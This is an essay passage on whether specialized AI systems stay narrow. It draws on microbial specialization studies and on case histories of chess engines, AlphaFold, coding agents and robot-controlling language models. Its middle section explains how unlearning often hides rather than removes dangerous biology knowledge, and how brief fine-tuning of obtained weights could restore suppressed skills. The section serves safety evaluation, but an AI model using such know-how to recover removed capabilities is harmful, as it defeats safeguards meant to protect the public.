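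Microbes leave few useful fossils, so both studies inferred their rates from living species. Biologists compare the species' genes to build a family tree, then label each species as a specialist or a generalist. The standard model has six unknown rates, three for each type: how often a species splits in two, how often it dies out, and how often it changes into the other type. A computer tries a set of values and works back from the living species towards their common ancestor to calculate how probable the tree and labels would be. It then adjusts the values until it finds those that make the tree and labels most probable.

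A lone generalist among many specialist cousins, for example, suggests that a specialist became a generalist. But nobody can observe the ancestors, so the estimates also depend heavily on how common each type is today. Suppose both types split and die out at the same rates. Their shares eventually settle where changes in the two directions balance. If s is the share of specialists, q₁ the rate of change from generalist to specialist and q₂ the rate of change back, then

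q₁(1 − s) = q₂s

and q₁/q₂ is s/(1 − s). If 80 per cent of the species are specialists, changes towards specialism will look four times as frequent as changes back.

*Testing hypotheses about ecological specialization using phylogenetic trees* (Nosil and Mooers, 2005) found this pattern in plant-eating insects. The more specialists a tree contained, the more strongly the estimated rates favoured specialization. The archaea may have the same problem. Of 425 types, 91 had a narrow pH range and 87 a broad one. The other 247 each came from a single soil, and the researchers counted them all as specialists when they estimated the rates. The formula alone gives a ratio of about 3.9 with those 247 types included, which is a large part of the sixfold difference, and about 1 without them.

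Family trees can also make a trait appear to affect how fast species form when it has no effect. Suppose one group of bacteria diversifies quickly because it has acquired a useful enzyme, and most of its members happen to be generalists. If a model lets the rates depend only on breadth, breadth will appear to cause the difference. A single unrelated shift can be enough to produce this error, according to *Shedding light on the 'dark side' of phylogenetic comparative methods*. On real trees, the model has even linked species formation to the length of species' names (LibreTexts, *Potential Pitfalls and How to Avoid Them*). Rabosky and Goldberg (2015) concluded in *Model inadequacy and mistaken inferences of trait-dependent speciation* that many published links between traits and species formation may not be real.

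Gubry-Rangin and colleagues guarded against this by comparing 18 models, including some in which rates could vary for reasons unrelated to pH. In the best model, some lineages diversified faster than others, but breadth did not explain the difference. Sriswasdi and colleagues did not test models of this kind, so part of their 19-fold difference could have another cause.

Their tree also included only 545 of the 9,464 specialists they had identified, compared with 710 of the 759 generalists. If a tree contains only one of four closely related specialists, three recent splits disappear, and the remaining species looks like a lineage that has not split for a long time. The missing species would therefore make specialists appear slower to form new species than they are.

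Sriswasdi and colleagues got similar results after randomly removing a fifth of the species from their tree, and after classifying specialists differently. But removing more species can't show how the species already missing from the tree would have changed the results. Mynard, Algar and colleagues (2023) simulated family trees with known true rates in *Impact of Phylogenetic Tree Completeness and Mis-specification of Sampling Fractions*. False links between traits and diversification became more common when a tree lacked at least 40 per cent of its species and some branches were much less complete than others.

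So it is not surprising that studies using the same kind of model as Sriswasdi and colleagues disagree. In *High speciation rate of niche specialists in hot springs*, He, Wang and colleagues (2023) found that specialists formed new species faster than generalists, and that changes towards generalism outnumbered changes towards specialism in most of the hot stream they sampled. *Ecological and evolutionary processes involved in shaping microbial habitat generalists and specialists* reports that specialists also formed species faster in urban parks. *Bacterial generalists and fungal specialists play important roles in maintaining community stability* found opposite patterns in bacteria and fungi living with the same algae.

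*Is specialization an evolutionary dead end?* (Day, Hua and Bromham, 2016) applied the same set of measures to ten family trees of different organisms. Specialization looked like a dead end in two, those of a group of plants that rely on particular pollinators and a group of flies that rely on particular hosts. In most of the others, the pattern was indistinguishable from one in which specialization had no effect.

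Over long periods, specialists can become generalists again, but we can't say with much confidence how often they do. Nosil and Mooers compared models in which specialists can never become generalists with models in which they can. Across 15 groups of plant-eating insects, the evidence usually counted strongly against the first kind of model, regardless of how many specialists a group contained. They also found two cases in which generalists had clearly descended from specialists.

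### Skills trained away and skills never learned

Researchers can measure more directly how lasting a gap in a network's knowledge is by training the network on what it lacks and recording how much training it needs to catch up. The result depends on whether the developer left the subject out of the original training or let the network learn it and then trained it to stop using that knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues compared models trained on data without dangerous biology with models whose knowledge of it researchers had suppressed after ordinary training. The first group substantially resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of text about the missing subject, more than ten times what the second group could withstand. But 300 million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the models' original training data, so a much larger amount might still teach them the subject.

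Shilov and colleagues found a similar difference after deleting the weights they had reserved for biology. Their model needed seven times as many retraining steps as a model treated with a standard unlearning method to match an ordinary model at predicting biology articles.

Psychologists use a related test for human memory. Someone who can't recite a poem learned at school may still relearn it faster than a new one, and the saving is

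1 − (training needed to relearn) / (training needed to learn the first time)

If the deletion left no trace of biology, Shilov and colleagues' result implies that the unlearned model needed about 86 per cent (1 − 1/7) less training to relearn the subject than a model that had never learned it. The deletion probably left some traces, so the real figure may differ, but the result suggests that the unlearned model had kept most of what it needed.

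A small example shows why relearning is faster. Suppose a skill takes two stages, such as recognizing a kind of problem and then producing the answer. Let the weights a and b be the strengths of the stages, so that the skill as a whole has strength ab, and let training aim for a strength of 1. With a loss of ½(ab − 1)², each step of gradient descent adds

ηb(1 − ab) to a, and ηa(1 − ab) to b

so each weight improves faster when the other is already strong.

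Unlearning might reduce b to 0 but leave a at 1. The skill then has no strength and would appear to be missing in a test. But the intact stage lets b grow quickly, and with a step size of 0.01 the skill returns to 90 per cent of full strength in about 150 steps. A network that never learned the skill, which might start with both weights at 0.1, needs about 340. The gap is wider for skills with more stages. With four stages, recovery from one weight at 0 and the rest at 1 takes about 100 steps, while a network that starts with all four at 0.1 needs about 5,000.

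Real networks are far more complicated, but developers who suppress a skill have a reason to leave most stages intact. Other skills use those stages too, so damaging them would make the whole model worse. Blocking a late stage is enough to lower the score. This fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that most of the unlearning methods they tested hide knowledge.

The way a model came to lack a skill suggests, but does not establish, how much of that skill remains. Michaud and colleagues used a penalty on weights to remove a skill that toy networks had learned, and a little retraining did not restore it.

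A specialist trained from scratch lacks far more than a general model with one subject removed. The general model can already process language and only needs to learn the subject, while the specialist may have to learn language first.

### Missing parts and unused parts

An evaluator could test whether a network lacks the parts of a skill or merely fails to use them by retraining it on half of the missing subject and testing it on the other half. If the network could then answer questions about facts that were not in the retraining, it must have kept some of those facts.

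The evaluator would need to give the same retraining to a similar network that had never learned the subject, such as one trained on data filtered to exclude it. Some answers might improve only because the network learned the format of the test during retraining, or because one fact makes another easier to guess. If both networks improved by the same amount, the improvement would not be evidence of hidden knowledge.

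The viruses fell between these cases. They could not infect their former hosts, but they had to change only one part to do so again. The *E. coli* that had lost the DNA for using ribose had no part they could change to regain that ability. Counting the hosts or foods that each could use would not have shown this difference.

Continued training on the specialty alone is unlikely to close either kind of gap. The viruses regained the ability to infect their lost hosts when the researchers selected for it, and a network similarly needs some training that rewards the missing skill or a closely related one. The risk is greater for a network that has kept the parts of the skill, because a small amount of such training may be enough, and a developer could include it without meaning to restore the skill.

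The difference matters most when other people can change the system. If a developer has trained a language model to discuss only chess, someone who obtains its weights may need only a short run of fine-tuning to make it discuss everything else. The weights of a chess engine would bring that person almost no closer to a chatbot, because the engine has never learned a language.

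## What has happened to narrow AI products

Companies and volunteers have kept improving some specialized AI systems for years, so their histories are also evidence of whether such systems stay narrow. The record is short, and it is biased because people mostly write about famous systems, overlooking those that kept doing one job and those that companies quietly dropped. Each version also tended to have more data and computation than the one before, so a broader successor may have done better because of those extra resources. The cases can therefore show how systems broaden and who broadens them, but not how often this happens.

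### Chess engines

Developers have optimized the chess engine Stockfish for a single task for longer than almost any other AI system. Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo points over version 15, released in 2022, and Stockfish 17 gained up to 46 more. Adding the gains of versions 18 and 19 gives a total of 186 points, or an expected score of about 74 per cent against version 15. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because each gain is the largest the developers measured.

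Stockfish's developers have deliberately broadened the program once, and only slightly. For version 15.1, they added Fischer Random positions to the training data. The program improved most, by up to 50 rating points, at a variant in which each side's pieces start in a different random order. It also improved at ordinary chess, though a new network design in the same version may explain that.

Speed gives Stockfish's developers a strong reason to keep the program narrow. On the fastest hardware, it can search more than 500 million positions a second, and slower evaluation would reduce that number. The developers therefore remove parts the program doesn't need. In version 19, they removed some inputs about threatened pieces that had become redundant, along with a second network that had been evaluating some positions badly. Stockfish 19 also shuts down if it receives an invalid position, so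 it can't be used for anything other than valid chess positions.

### From AlphaGo to MuZero

Stockfish's developers train its network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by Leela Chess Zero, a rival engine. Leela copies the method of AlphaZero, which belongs to a line of systems that did broaden.

Google's DeepMind built AlphaGo to play Go. It learned first from human games and then from games against itself, and in 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games. AlphaZero used nearly the same procedure for Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, starting from only the rules. In a match of 1,000 chess games against Stockfish 8, it won 155 and lost 6. MuZero, which DeepMind announced in 2019, didn't need to be given the rules. It learned to predict the aspects of a game that mattered for choosing good moves, so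 DeepMind could also use it on 57 Atari video games.

DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so no single network in the line from AlphaGo to MuZero became broad. A MuZero network that has mastered chess can't play Go. The training method did broaden, because the researchers wanted a general way to learn and removed the parts that tied AlphaGo to Go. They could have made AlphaGo better at Go without extending the method to other games.

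Each of these networks is narrow, but a company that has the method can produce one for a new game with little redesign. This is roughly how Drexler expected general learning in a laboratory to produce narrow services. Stockfish, the narrower program, also recovered. Its developers added a small neural network in 2020, and by version 16 it was regularly winning the main computer championships, with Leela as the other finalist in most of them.

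### From AlphaFold 2 to AlphaFold 3

In the AlphaFold line, the weights themselves came to cover more than their original task. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to predict the shape of a single protein chain. Soon after DeepMind published the code in 2021, outside scientists found that if they joined two proteins with an artificial linker, the system could often predict how they fit together, although nobody had trained it to do that. Contacts within a folded chain obey much the same physics as contacts between two chains, so the ability transferred, but the new task was still close to the system's specialty.

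DeepMind then trained a version for groups of proteins, and in 2024 it released AlphaFold 3, a single new network that also handles DNA, RNA and the small molecules that make up most drugs. The obvious reason is that biologists and drug companies want to know what a protein binds to as well as its shape. This broader specialist was more accurate than leading programs with narrower specialties at predicting how small molecules attach to proteins and how proteins attach to DNA and RNA.

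Redesigning AlphaFold to handle any kind of molecule made it prone to predicting neat structures for parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. The developers corrected this by adding predictions from the older, protein-only system to the training data. AlphaFold 3 still works only within structural biology, and its history gives no reason to think that a fourth version would go beyond it unless DeepMind wanted it to.

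### The olympiad system and o3

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi, a system OpenAI tuned for one contest, with a later general model. o1-ioi competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for secondary-school students. OpenAI built it by giving its general model o1 more reinforcement learning on programming. Engineers also designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, ran them on test inputs it had generated, grouped programs that gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups.

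OpenAI measured what each step added, using ratings from simulated contests on the website CodeForces:

| System | What OpenAI added | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Nothing specific to contests | 1673 |
| o1-ioi | More reinforcement learning on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi | A filter for programs that failed the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi | The full selection procedure | 2214 |
| o3 | Much more reinforcement learning, without the selection procedure | 2724 |

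The extra training on programming added 134 points, and the hand-built selection added 407. The next general model scored 510 points higher than the complete specialized system.

The olympiad gave a similar result. Under the contest limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, near the middle of the human field. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have scored 156 on average. OpenAI later had o3 write only about 1,000 programs for each of the same problems and submitted the 50 on which o3 had spent the most computation. These scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow but simple solution and check its fast solution against it, which served part of the purpose of the engineers' procedure.

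The comparison is limited evidence about breadth. The olympiad system was a general model with extra training rather than a narrow one, and o3 had also trained on programming. OpenAI used much more computation to train o3 than o1, and it did not build a specialist with as much computation as o3. The result is better evidence that hand-built additions to a model stop being useful when a stronger model arrives.

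Procedures for grouping and ranking programs can still help a weaker model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) applied one to gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. It became the first open-weight model to reach a gold-medal score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics.

### Coding agents in the office

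A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, write programs and run them. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex appeared in 2025 as products for software developers, and people now use both for office work too.

According to VentureBeat, Anthropic noticed that people were using Claude Code, its programming tool, to research vacations, build slide decks and clean up their email, so in January 2026 it released Cowork, a version for people who don't program. The Decoder reports that Cowork runs on the same foundation as Claude Code. Anthropic has since begun to merge Cowork with ordinary chat, according to its product page, *Claude Cowork*.

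OpenAI found a similar pattern with Codex. *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (OpenAI, 2 June 2026) reported more than 5 million weekly users. About a fifth were "knowledge workers" rather than developers, and that group was growing more than three times as fast. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the median OpenAI employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that all such figures come from OpenAI. The company's staff are also not typical office workers. But Anthropic's decision to build a separate product suggests that the demand was real.

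The weights didn't have to broaden for this to happen, because the models were general from the start. Their tools were nearly general too. The programmer Simon Willison had long called Claude Code a "general agent" disguised as a developer tool. Willison (2026) explains in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* that Claude Code can help with anything a computer can do by running code or typed commands, which covers almost everything. The product had looked narrow because of its name, its intended customers and an interface that most people found forbidding. A safety case that treated Claude Code as a narrow system in 2025 would have relied on nothing stronger than these.

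### Language models that control robots

Language models at first only planned what a robot should do. Google's SayCan system of 2022 could break a job such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but other software had to move the robot (Williams, 2026, *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*). In 2023, Google researchers took an existing language model that could also interpret images and trained it on 130,000 robot demonstrations until it could output positions for the robot's gripper. Many specialized robot models are now built this way, starting from a general model.

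OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and advertised its skill at 3D design, among other things. An OpenAI employee then connected the model to a cheap robot arm, and by its fifth attempt it could paint a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Other people soon used the model to stack blocks and slice cucumbers.

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested Astra's control of robots more systematically, on 42 simulated tasks. Astra chose where the robot's hands should go, and ordinary software worked out how to move the joints. Astra succeeded in 22.5 per cent of 2,100 trials, compared with 19.3 per cent for the best of 40 purpose-built robot models. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, succeeded in 0.9 per cent with the same software, so the ability was new in Astra and did not come from the way the researchers had connected it to the robot.

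Astra's lead depended on which tasks the average included. On open-ended tasks, which often required understanding an instruction, it succeeded 31 per cent of the time, while the best purpose-built model succeeded 2 per cent of the time. On tasks that needed precision, Astra succeeded 4 per cent of the time and the best purpose-built model 17 per cent. Astra almost never built a tower of blocks, which one purpose-built model did in 79 per cent of trials. Written task descriptions, which the purpose-built models did not receive, may also have helped Astra.

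Nobody outside OpenAI knows where the skill came from. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) compares language models' robot ratings with their scores on programming tests. The two usually rise together, since the models control robots by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, was rated 382 points higher than expected from its programming scores. On Playground's scale, a gap that size multiplies a model's odds of beating a given rival by about nine. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was 190 points above the trend, while some other new models were close to the trend. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, suspects that developers have started training their models specifically for robots. If so, OpenAI broadened Astra on purpose. Otherwise, the skill is a side effect of other training, perhaps in 3D design, and is much larger than the effects found in most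 of the transfer experiments.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) gave language models control of a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and programs it had written. It was then tested in ten new rooms per task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models got only five dishes into the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher.

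Results like these depend heavily on what connects the language model to the motors. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pre-trained controller. The combined system is then general, though one of its parts is still specialized.

### Purpose-built robot models

Specialized robot models have been improving too. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest one on 10 November 2026. The company tested it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, using humanoid robots to pick metal brackets out of bins and place them in the right containers. The robots succeeded 96 per cent of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot "Brain," Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). A second model kept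 track of the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

The factory result can't be compared directly with Astra's 61 out of 100, because the factory test involved one well-defined task and the simulation involved ten very different ones. DeepMind did not disclose how many attempts the robots made or how long they took, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Still, factories need this kind of repeated task done, and nobody has reported a general language model doing one as reliably on a real production line.

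Specialized models are also becoming broader within robotics. Gemini Robotics 2.5 can control several kinds of robot, and Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, including tying a bow and transferring liquids. A smaller relative, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, can adapt to an unfamiliar robot with fewer than 200 examples. DeepMind made it adaptable because customers have different robots.

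### Which part broadened

| Line of systems | Weights | Product | Composite system | Who caused the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | Slightly broader, through Fischer Random | Still chess | No broader | Its developers |
| AlphaGo to MuZero | One game per network | No single broad product | No broader | Researchers who wanted a general method |
| AlphaFold 2 to 3 | Broader within structural biology | More kinds of molecule | No major change | DeepMind, with some discoveries by users |
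| Olympiad system to o3 | General throughout | A general model replaced a tuned one | Lost its hand-built selection procedure | OpenAI |
| Coding agents | General from the start | Spread from programming to office work | Gained easier access to files and tools | Users, then the companies |
| OpenAI's models and robots | Gained robot control | Spread to robots experimentally | Often includes a trained controller | Users and researchers, perhaps also OpenAI |

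More training on the original task did not turn a specialist into a general system in any of these lines. The closest case was AlphaFold 2's unplanned ability to handle pairs of proteins. Some specialists broadened because their developers gave them new data or a new design, and the products that broadened most already contained a general model.

### The cost of training and the cost of running

Training one model for many uses can save a lot of money. Suppose a general model costs $1 billion to train and answers 100 billion requests over its life. Training then adds one cent to the cost of each request. If 1 per cent of the requests are for translation, a company that trained a separate translation model could spread its training cost over only 1 billion requests. To match the general model's training cost per request, it would have to train its model for $10 million or less.

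Running costs favour the specialist. If a specialized model costs F to build and s per request to run, and a general model costs g per request, the specialist becomes cheaper overall after

F / (g − s)

requests. With a building cost of $1 million, and running costs of $5 per thousand requests for the general model and $1 for the specialist, that takes 250 million requests. If the general model's cost falls to $2.50 per thousand, it takes about 670 million. These numbers are invented, but the formula suggests where each kind of system should survive. Specialists should do well at tasks that people repeat enormously often, such as transcribing speech, and general models should take the many tasks that are too rare to justify a model of their own.

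The gap in running costs can be large in robotics. In one real-robot test, Playground found that the best language model succeeded on the hardest tasks only about once in ten attempts, and that each success took about half an hour and $115 of computation. Most of that went on failed attempts. Each attempt cost only about $12, so a more reliable model would be far cheaper per success. Speed is a harder problem. Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) describes a simulated run in which Astra controlled a robot's movement for 30 seconds. This took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each. The simulation had to pause during every call, so the whole run took nearly three hours.

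A specialized model can take over the fast part of the work. Galbot Team also had Astra share control of a robot with a learned robot model, which cut Astra's token use from 1.13 billion to 625 million over 50 trials. Williams notes that Astra is far too large to run on board a robot, so a robot would probably need a small local model in case its internet connection failed. The same machine may therefore end up using a general model to decide what to do and a specialized model to do it.

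### The 2020 debate about whether generality pays

In 2020, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-3, people interested in AI risk debated whether the market would favour general or specialized systems. Those who expected specialization observed that building two systems for two tasks was usually easier than building one system for both. For example, training a separate network for each Atari game was easier than training one network to play them all. They also pointed out that larger organisms have more specialized cells and more complex economies have more specialized workers.

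Others answered that people could ask GPT-3 for things in plain English, including tasks that nobody had trained a specialized system to do. They added that general systems would be useful wherever buyers didn't know in advance which tasks would come up, and that combining several specialized systems adds costs.

The case for generality has held up much better in language and office work. People discovered what coding agents were good for by typing in requests, while a company selling a separate product for each task would have had to guess those uses first. One suggestion in 2020 was to settle the matter by comparing the cost of GPT-3 with the total cost of the specialized language systems it could replace. That comparison would have missed some of the value of generality, because it could only include tasks that already had specialized systems.

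The observation about Atari was correct for MuZero, and chess engines still benefit from extreme specialization. Both have an unlimited supply of training data, which office work lacks. A chess program can play itself any number of times, and the result is always clear. One participant in the 2020 debate made the same point by arguing that, given a trillion Shakespearean sonnets, the most efficient way to build a sonnet writer would probably be to train it only on those, but since there are so few, it helps to learn English from other texts first. Longpre and colleagues' comparison of single-language and multilingual models fits this argument. Robot demonstrations are also scarce, which helps explain why developers build robot models from general ones.

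Defenders of specialization could also cite Drexler's expectation that AI will take over its own development, which would make F in the formula above very small. There are early signs of this in robotics, where DeepMind uses its general model Gemini 4 Argon to generate simulated training data for its robot models and to diagnose their failures. If building a specialist became cheap enough, companies would have a reason to replace general models with narrow ones in many products, though they would still need the general model to build the narrow ones.
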